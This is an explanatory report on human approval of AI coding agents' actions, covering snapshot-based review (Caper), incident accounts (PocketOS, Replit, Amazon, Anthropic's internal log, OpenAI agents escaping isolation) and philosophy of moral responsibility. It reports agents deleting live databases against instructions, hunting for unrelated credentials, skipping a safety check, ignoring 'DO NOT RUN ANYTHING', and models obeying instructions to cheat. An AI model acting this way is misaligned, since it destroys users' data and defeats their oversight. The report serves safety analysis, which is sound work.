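Monitoring works well against harm that builds up over many steps, such as an agent that keeps searching for passwords after a refusal. It is much less useful against a single fast action, such as a deletion. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did little monitoring, so in practice software does much of it.

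Some automatic monitors can't stop an action. When one Claude agent delegates work to another, auto mode reviews the second agent's actions again after that agent finishes. If it finds a problem, it delivers the second agent's report to the first with a warning attached, but the actions have already taken effect. The limits on repeated refusals are stronger because they interrupt the agent in an attended session. But they count only actions that the reviewer blocked, so an agent whose harmful actions all pass review never reaches them.

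### Making actions reversible

Approving an action matters less when it can be undone, as when a team can restore a deleted branch. Auto mode already relies on this when it lets the agent edit project files without review. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it.

When an agent issues a command, Caper first saves a snapshot of the agent's closed environment. It then runs the command with the network disconnected and records which files change, which sensitive files the command reads and what connections it attempts. A reviewer model compares these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

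This helps because neither people nor reviewer models can always tell from a command's text what it will do. In one test, the user asked for a routine database update, but the update command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

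Wu, Chen and colleagues compared the two designs inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same reviewer model. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. The researchers built the second set themselves around the problem Caper solves. Both designs used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

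Undoing harm afterwards worked less well. In another system, YoloFS, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could reverse them. It reversed changes in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks. Harm remained in 33 of the other 36, so an agent is a poor choice to judge whether it has just made a mistake.

Restoring a snapshot also undoes only the changes made inside the environment it covers. It can't recall a password that has reached another computer, a payment, or a message to a customer. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off the network, but then the agent can't do work meant to change something outside, such as deleting branches on a shared server. For high-stakes actions, Wu, Chen and colleagues recommend human review as well.

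## What has gone wrong when no person approved the action?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, is the fullest account. According to Crane, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The deletion happened in five steps.

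1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, which means that a password or key it needed did not work as expected.
3. Instead of reporting the problem, it decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS.
4. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program use another company's service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the same token could also delete storage.
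5. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using, and its backups went too. Crane says it took nine seconds.

The deletion most likely happened on Friday 24 April, though news reports disagree about the date. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he described 23 April as the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies that it happened on the Saturday. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

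The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses, his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

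Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site and, according to Leib, restored the database within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the whole recovery took two days. The lasting damage was much smaller than early reports suggested, but this was partly luck, because Crane did not know those backups existed and the deletion had made his ordinary backups look unavailable.

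### Where could a person have stopped it?

The easiest place to involve the developer was the credential mismatch. Whatever Cursor's designers intended, the agent behaved like one at level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, trying an alternative instead of going back to its user. If it had stopped, the developer would only have had to decide what to do about a test environment key that didn't work, without having to judge a command.

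The search for a token was a much less promising place to require human approval. Coding agents read files all the time, and many do it without asking. Even if asked, few people would refuse to let an agent open a file in its own project.

Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether a permission prompt for the deletion was switched off, failed, or appeared and was approved. Anyone shown the command would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb", but not the word "production". A developer who read it carefully would probably have wondered why a small fix in a test environment required deleting anything. But a developer who believed the volume belonged to the test environment might have approved it, and one who had already answered fifty prompts that day might not have read it.

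Railway was in the best position to write a useful warning, because it could check which service was using the volume. Crane complains that there was no such warning and no request to type "DELETE". But the agent was using Railway's API, the interface meant for programs, rather than its website, and any question the API asks goes back to the program that made the request. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that the agent would have answered "yes". One described a better design, in which a dangerous request first returns a list of everything it would affect and a code needed to go ahead. That might have corrected the agent's mistake about which database it was deleting, but it would still have left the decision to the agent.

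### Two entrances with different rules

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but API deletions took effect immediately and could not be undone.

The difference made some sense before agents. People using a website click on the wrong thing, so they need a way to undo it. Programs using an API do what somebody wrote them to do, usually after testing, and a delay would interfere with their work. An agent also uses the API but chooses its actions as it goes, so it has the power of a tested script without the testing. Crane made a similar point to Leib when he said that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

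After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. In this case the delay would have worked better than a permission prompt, because nobody would have had to recognise the danger in advance. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so with the delay in place he could have cancelled it. His customers might then have lost minutes instead of a weekend.

A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work required. On either account, a key created for managing web addresses could destroy a database. When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, as Information Age reports, "Didn't give it access, it found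 it". The distinction matters for blame but not for security, since an agent can use any key it can read.

### Asking the agent to ask

PocketOS had a rule against this kind of action. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the agent listed the instructions it had violated, including one never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane says that instruction matches both Cursor's standing instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules.

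The agent's answer, which many headlines called a confession, is poor evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards for a user who was plainly looking for an admission. Live Science notes that agents can produce text to appease the user. The quoted rule is more informative. Read literally, it did not cover the agent's request to Railway, which was not a command in git, the version-control system that stores a project's history and branches. A careful colleague would have understood that the rule applied to databases too, but PocketOS was relying on the agent to make the same inference.

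This checkpoint existed only as an instruction to the agent, so the person was relying on the agent to decide that the rule applied, ask, and wait for an answer. With an enforced checkpoint, the software holds the action until a person answers, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

A system that is only instructed to ask first is at level 7 or higher on the 1978 scale, because the command runs whether or not anyone has replied. The instruction sounds like level 5, where the computer acts only if the person approves. The user can easily miss the difference because the agent usually does ask, and the instruction then looks the same on the screen as an enforced approval step. Crane describes system prompts, the standing instructions a product gives to its model, as "advisory, not enforcing".

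The difference is clearer in a case involving Replit, another maker of coding agents. In July 2025, Fortune reported that Replit's agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025). The user, a software engineer, had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent later stated that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty, an explanation that deserves as much caution as the one from PocketOS.

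The user had explicitly asked for a checkpoint and thought there was one, but the freeze was only an instruction and did not block the command. An approver would have had a much easier job here than at PocketOS, since they would have needed to know only that nothing was supposed to change that day, not which volume belonged to which environment. Anyone who read the prompt would very likely have refused. Removing the agent's permission to change the live database until the freeze ended would have been even more reliable, and it would not have required anyone to pay attention.

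Enforcement can fail too. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the enforcement of plan mode, which should have kept the agent from acting. Users often can't tell whether such a mode is enforced. Several people on Hacker News suspected that plan mode in their coding agents was only an instruction, because they had seen agents edit files while it was on.

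Even a checkpoint that holds the action is of little use if the agent can approve it itself. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would not stop an agent that already has the volume's details. Email is not much better if the agent can read the user's inbox, as many computer-use agents can. A text message to a phone that the agent can't access would work, and so would a physical security key.

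Companies have good reasons to delete some things automatically, such as clearing out old test environments every night. One forum commenter objected that requiring human approval for every destructive request would make such automation impossible. A company could still get most of the benefit of human approval by giving its nightly job a token that can delete only test environments and requiring a person to approve any other destructive request.

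### The second person at Amazon

Amazon's case differs because the company normally had a human checkpoint, which the engineers involved did not use. In mid-December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*) that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that the agent had concluded it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

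Amazon disputes much of the story. It says that the cause was an engineer's misconfigured access, not AI, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It also says that the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS entirely false.

Two people could have stopped the deletion. The first was the engineer. Amazon told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, but it is not clear whether it did so this time. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that it did not. If it did, the engineer may well have agreed, because deleting and rebuilding a cloud environment is an ordinary way to clear a fault and would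 have looked like the quickest way to finish the job.

The second was a colleague. AWS engineers normally need another person's approval before making changes like these, but according to the newspaper, the engineers involved did not require it. A colleague with no stake in finishing the task would have had more reason to ask what the environment was for and who was using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of independent approver. It is hard to say how likely the colleague would have been to refuse, because that depends on whether the request mentioned that customers were using the service.

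The other missing barrier was a limit on access. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. This engineer's permissions were broader than expected, so Kiro's were too. Amazon describes this as a problem of access, not AI autonomy. It is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but in this case the agent came up with the idea of deleting it.

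Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but part of its response was to add a human checkpoint, mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The review covers access, but not necessarily each action. Reviewers therefore have fewer decisions to make and can make them more carefully, but once they have granted access, the agent may still have a wide choice of what to do with it.

### Near misses inside Anthropic

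Most accounts of agents going wrong involve visible damage. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its own agents' misbehaviour. Besides the deleted remote branches, it includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic has published further examples adapted from the log and described three actions that its reviewer model blocked during the company's own work. The last column of this table, added for this report, shows what a human approver would have had to notice.

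| The situation | What the agent did or tried to do | What an approver would have had to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings files for other tokens | That the agent was looking for keys, not settings |
| A safety check stopped a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | One extra option in a familiar command |
| An upload to an internal drive failed | Tried to publish the same report on a public site (blocked) | That the new destination was public |
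| A user asked for read-only access to billing | Chose a role with full administrative control (blocked) | What the name of the role allowed |
| A long session on a large computing cluster | Tried to kill processes on about 2,000 units of the cluster and queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs (blocked) | How many machines were involved, and whose work was on them |

In the first three cases, as in the PocketOS deletion, the agent had a legitimate goal, the permitted route to it failed, and the agent took another route that nobody had authorised. The first case is very close to PocketOS, except that in Anthropic's published version the agent only searched for tokens.

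This suggests adding a checkpoint when a login fails or a system denies the agent access, since the agent's next step is then more likely to be one the user didn't foresee. Products mostly base permission prompts on the type of command, so they can miss these moments. Pausing at every error would be impractical because agents constantly run into failed tests and missing files, but login and permission errors are rarer and easy for software to detect.

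Anthropic attributes all three incidents named from the log to overeager behaviour. It treats honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, as a separate category. Both can occur in the same incident. At PocketOS, the agent was overeager when it used a token it had happened to find. If its later account is accurate, it also made an honest mistake by assuming that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A warning that the volume was live might have prevented that mistake, but the agent did not have permission to delete even a test volume.

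In the three blocked cases, the agent then found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user. A person might have caught these actions too, but the attempt to kill processes on 2,000 units came in a long session, and Anthropic's paid testers did worst after many prompts. Anthropic described these cases while announcing that automatic review would become the default, so it had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones. It doesn't say how many harmful actions the reviewer let through in the same period.

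### When the sandbox fails first

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and no person had approved it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, so the isolation that was supposed to make approval unnecessary had already failed.

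### What incident reports leave out

These cases don't show how often unsupervised agents cause harm, because people rarely write about sessions in which nothing went wrong. The account of the PocketOS incident would be the same whether one unsupervised session in a thousand ended in similar harm or one in ten million.

Harms that a person approved are also mostly missing from collections of public incidents, because the absence of a human is part of what makes an incident worth reporting. When a developer clicks "yes" and an agent deletes a database, people are likely to blame the developer, and the incident may never become public. Yet Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions found serious, unrequested harm in some sessions that had manual approval.

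Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools than without them. It is one of the few organisations that could find out, because it has records of both kinds of work. Outsiders see only the incidents that someone chose to disclose, so they cannot check the comparison.

Blocked actions rarely get into the public record either. At Gusto, the payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one refusal by the reviewer model. Some of those refusals were surely false alarms and others may have prevented damage, but no incident database can show which were which.

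The people who write the accounts often have something at stake. Crane was a customer who had just lost his data and had contacted lawyers. Railway's explanation of the deletion also promotes its own agent and safety features. Databases that compile such accounts can add errors. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has a machine-written summary that reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The entry also lists PocketOS, which serves mainly car rental companies, under real estate.

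Better investigations would help with some of this. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, far more than outsiders have been able to do at PocketOS, Replit or Amazon. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and access to the models involved, so they can run them in similar situations. It also wants them to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, because they cannot tell from a single incident how often the same thing happened unnoticed.

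## Who is morally responsible when an unsupervised agent causes harm?

After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Jer Crane criticised Cursor and Railway, and his critics replied that he had given the agent too much access. Both sides assumed that some person was to blame. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether a person is always to blame when a machine chooses its own actions.

### The argument for a gap

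Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for the things they use. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is. The line between them depends on a shared understanding of what a candle does, which for more complicated machines comes from the operating manual. Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

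1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator can't predict this either, and often can't supervise the machine, because it has information she lacks or works too fast for her to follow.
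4. So nobody has enough control over the particular act, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for it.

One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross. It drives into a hole and is lost. The operator on Earth gave no command that caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

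Matthias did not think a human checkpoint could solve the problem. He discussed a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and pointed out that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. Developers who leave a coding agent running overnight could make much the same argument about approving its commands.

The argument fits coding agents imperfectly. Unlike the Mars vehicle, the model in a coding agent usually doesn't learn as it works, although the files, instructions and results it reads keep changing. This makes little difference to the second premise, because the model's maker still can't predict what it will do in a repository the maker has never seen. The third premise fits less well. Nobody can steer a vehicle on Mars in real time, but software can hold a deletion until somebody reads it. The user of an unsupervised coding agent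 lacks control mostly because of an ordinary human decision to do without it.

### Responsibility for the choice to delegate

One reply to Matthias is therefore that a person can be responsible for harm because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but he is still responsible for it because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission. If it unlawfully kills civilians, the commander can be culpable for the decision to use it.

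Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without a proper warning, but treats that as separate from responsibility for what the machine did. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't help anyone foresee a particular failure.

That standard seems too strict. Someone who drives a car whose brakes fail once in every hundred stops can't predict which stop they will fail on, but we would still blame the driver for the crash. The driver only needed to know that the risk was serious and avoidable. Likewise, a company that lets an agent act unsupervised on its live database can be at fault without foreseeing the exact command that causes harm.

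The reply works less well when the person did not know the risk or did not really choose it. Someone who started using Claude Code after August 2026 and never opened the settings did not decide to give up approving commands. Anthropic made that decision for them, so if responsibility belongs to whoever made the choice, a good part of it belongs to Anthropic.

Choosing to delegate to an agent also doesn't mean choosing everything it may do afterwards. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He is responsible for leaving an agent free to negotiate in his name overnight, but it would be a stretch to say that he chose the sponsorship.

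### Too many responsible people, or no special gap

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, disagrees with Matthias and thinks AI harms leave too many people responsible, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to explain oneself to those one has harmed. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to walk away saying it had nothing to do with him.

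Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it treats a brief gap in the fog as good visibility. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer for the whole crash, because responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. The size of each person's contribution changes only how strong their duty to answer is.

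This gives victims somebody to turn to, but it does not refute Matthias on blame, because Carol and Dan can both answer fully and still be blameless. Kiener accepts that it also leaves a practical problem, since when many people owe an answer, each can wait for the others to give one.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He opposes both the pessimists who would halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it, and argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new machines. History partly supports him, since people learned to hold someone responsible for railways and factories. But flexibility shows only that people can find someone to hold responsible, and Matthias worried about whether they choose fairly.

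A related view accepts that there may be nobody to blame but denies that this matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society accepts this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of care. Engineers largely have one for bridges, but nobody has yet settled one for AI systems. They also object to letting technical experts set the standard, because experts may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. For coding agents, the people best able to say how many missed deletions are tolerable mostly work for the companies that sell the agents.

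In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. The argument has little bearing on a code repository, whatever its merits in a hospital, because deleting the wrong branch is a mistake, not a tragic choice.

### One gap or four

Much of this disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four, each of which can fail on its own. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to agents.

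| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How an agent could leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Everyone has a reasonable excuse, because nobody could have predicted the deletion |
| Moral accountability | People explain their reasons and actions to one another | A developer can't tell her colleague why the agent chose that branch |
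| Public accountability | Public bodies explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them | An agent closes a benefit claim, and the contractor that built it won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | User, tool maker and cloud host each assume that one of the others blocks dangerous commands |

Matthias was writing about culpability and Kiener about something close to moral accountability, so both could be right about the same crash. The distinctions also show why one remedy is rarely enough. A complete log of an agent's commands helps a developer explain what happened, but it may show that nobody was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a fund to compensate victims could even weaken people's sense that preventing the harm was their job.

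Nyholm and Lang suggest that people involved with opaque diagnostic systems in hospitals should volunteer to take responsibility even when they are not strictly to blame. An agent's maker could do this by promising to explain any damage its product does and help repair it. Google's terms for Gemini in Chrome instead make the user responsible for whatever the agent does.

The duty to prevent harm gets the least attention of the four, perhaps because people don't notice it has been neglected until something goes wrong. People can fail to fulfill it because they don't realize they have it, or because they do but lack the training, time or motivation to act on it. For example, more warnings in the documentation would not do much to help a developer who already knows she should review changes to a live system but has a deadline that afternoon.

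### When a checkpoint supplies someone to blame

Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that a person will be held responsible for too much. Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its designers.

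In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water level. The operators inferred it from the level in a different tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. The operators did make the decisions that led to the meltdown, but they relied on information that somebody else had chosen to give them.

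Elish finds the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The self-driving software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while the software was driving. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and who faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. Her job was to sit through uneventful hours and then react within seconds, which people are known to do badly.

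One of Elish's smaller examples closely resembles a permission prompt. In 2015, Tesla proposed that a self-driving car should ask its driver to approve each lane change by clicking the turn signal. The car would choose and carry out the manoeuvre, and the click would mark it as approved by the driver.

Permission prompts can work this way too. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing agents, although companies give them few means of doing it well. A user who approves a prompt showing only "python3 setup.py" has little idea what will happen, like an operator watching the wrong tank.

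The user is sometimes to blame, though. Elish's operators could not get the information they needed, but a developer who approves a plainly destructive command without reading it often has that information on her screen. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could realistically be expected to read each prompt carefully, which is reasonable for three prompts a day but probably not for two hundred.

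### Does removing the checkpoint open a gap?

Suppose a developer reads and understands every command an agent proposes. She has the knowledge and control that Matthias requires, so if she approves a bad deletion, she can be to blame for that particular deletion. Without her review, nobody knows about the deletion before it happens. Removing that review creates a gap in culpability for the deletion, even if someone is still to blame for letting the agent run unsupervised.

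Now suppose she approves everything unread. Nobody knows about the deletion in this case either, but her name is in the log, so it looks as though somebody decided. Removing this checkpoint would remove her name without changing what anyone knows, so the gap exists even with the checkpoint in place.

Most real approvers fall somewhere between careful review and automatic approval. Anthropic's paid testers refused about one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw, so their approvals were not entirely automatic, but the rest of those commands would have run with a person's approval. At that rate, removing the approval prompts would mostly expose a gap in responsibility that already existed, while removing them from careful teams that check a handful of high-stakes changes would mostly create a new one.

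Exposing a responsibility gap has some value because it directs attention to people whose decisions were hidden by someone else's sign-off. Elish's counterexample suggests how this can happen. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and reports blamed the machine. Similarly, when an agent acts without any prompt, its user can't have approved the wrong thing. Critics can still blame her for leaving the agent unsupervised, as they blamed Crane, but they should then also ask who made it so easy to do.

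### What would count as meaningful control?

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control", often without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since the person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. In their account, control is meaningful only if it meets two conditions.

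Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. A system can give the right results without tracking the right thing. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies with great success, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. For an agent, the test is whether it would still have deleted the branch if the branch had held a colleague's unfinished work.

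The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This is less foresight than Matthias requires, because a person who understands the system and its weaknesses need not have predicted the particular act.

Neither condition involves approval, so the definition can be used to compare an approval with a rule. The table applies it to four ways of letting an agent delete branches. Git's ordinary delete command does not remove a branch that Git counts as unmerged, but the forced version does.

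| Arrangement | Does it track the relevant reasons? | Can its acts be traced to someone who understands them? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that allows every command beginning with "git branch", written to avoid prompts about listing | No. The rule treats listing and deleting alike, so everything depends on the agent | No, if the user didn't realise that the rule covered deletion |
| A rule that allows only Git's ordinary delete command | Partly. It protects unmerged work, but not a merged branch that a colleague wants to keep | Yes, if the user knows that limit |
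| An approval that nobody read | No. The user would have approved a harmful deletion too | Only to a name, unless she understood the risk when she stopped reading |
| An approval after careful reading | Yes, if the prompt shows what matters | Yes, if she understood the command |

The narrow rule does better than the unread approval on both conditions, even though under the rule no person takes part in the deletion as it happens. A standing rule can therefore preserve more human control than a prompt before every action, but only if its author knew what she was allowing. That may not be true of the many Claude Code users whose rules let the agent run any Python script.

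The row on unread approvals needs its final qualification. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who must check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the systems then prevent him from acting, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. A developer who decides on Monday to stop reading approval prompts, knowing that the agent holds an administrator's password, is in a similar position if the agent causes harm on Tuesday. But the pilot also relies on engineers and inspectors, and if they gave him a system he couldn't properly check, responsibility may trace back to them instead.

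Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge a weakness in their account. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, but it doesn't settle whose reasons those are. If a developer wants a tidy repository, her colleague wants to keep an old branch, and their employer wants the release out on time, an agent could track the reasons of any one of them and fail the other two. Meaningful control also doesn't make a system good, since the system could be tracking the reasons of someone with bad intentions.

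### Do people delegate in order not to know?

Leaving the details to a machine may also appeal to someone who wants a dishonest result without having to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program by writing a rule for each number ("if the roll is 2, report 2"), choosing a set of example reports for the program to learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second experiment, 801 people did the same task, but those in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls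 themselves, and about half delegated.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | About 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The figures were nearly the same in both experiments. The first randomly assigned people to delegate, so the drop in honesty can't simply be due to dishonest people choosing to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that a dial lets people profit without having to say "report a six", and so without seeing themselves as cheats. Even explicit rules led to more cheating than self-reporting, which the researchers had not expected.

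The result was milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they mostly do with coding agents. When 390 people wrote instructions, about 25% of the instructions asked for some dishonesty by the writers' own account, whether they were for a human or an AI model. In a later experiment on tax, people gave machines slightly more dishonest instructions, intending them to declare 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for human agents. A typed instruction such as "Get the tests passing by tonight" can still be as vague as a dial.

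Human and AI agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all well behind those now in use, so the rates may have changed. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop the three newer models from cheating in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, worked best.

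When someone delegates a task to a person, that person's conscience acts as a check. If a manager asks an employee to wipe an inconvenient record, the employee may refuse, or at least ask why. Giving the task to a compliant agent removes that check along with any approval prompt.

These experiments tested deliberate cheating for a few cents, so they provide little evidence about accidents such as the one at PocketOS. They also measured what people asked for, not whom anyone blamed afterwards. But they do give a reason not to accept a vague instruction as an excuse. If people sometimes give vague instructions to avoid knowing what the agent does, their ignorance is partly their own doing. Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid controls that make such ignorance easy to claim, and always give people the option of doing the task themselves.

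### Dividing responsibility for one deletion

The PocketOS deletion involved five parties, though the company was so small that the user and the employer may have been nearly the same people. The table lists what each party knew, or had good reason to know, and what each could have done beforehand.

| Party | What it knew or should have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | That an agent was working with some access to the company's files | Required approval for commands, or watched the run |
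| PocketOS, the employer | That it had created a Railway token and kept it in a file; perhaps not that the token could delete storage | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup somewhere else |
| Cursor, the tool maker | That agents sometimes act against instructions, as one of its own users had found in December 2025 | Held destructive requests until a person answered, and stopped the agent when a credential failed |
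| Anthropic, the model maker | That its models sometimes look for other credentials after a login fails, if it had logged such cases by then | Trained the model to stop and report the problem |
| Railway, the infrastructure provider | That deletions through its API took effect at once, and that its easiest route produced tokens with more power than people needed | Applied its 48-hour delay to the API and made narrow tokens the obvious choice |

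None of them knew that the agent was about to delete the production database, but each party knew of something in its own part of the system that made such an accident more likely, and could have acted on that knowledge. If blame required knowledge of the particular act, Matthias would be right that nobody was to blame.

Railway bears the most responsibility in this comparison. It already protected website users against mistaken deletions, so it knew the danger and the remedy, and it could have extended that protection to the API before the incident instead of after.

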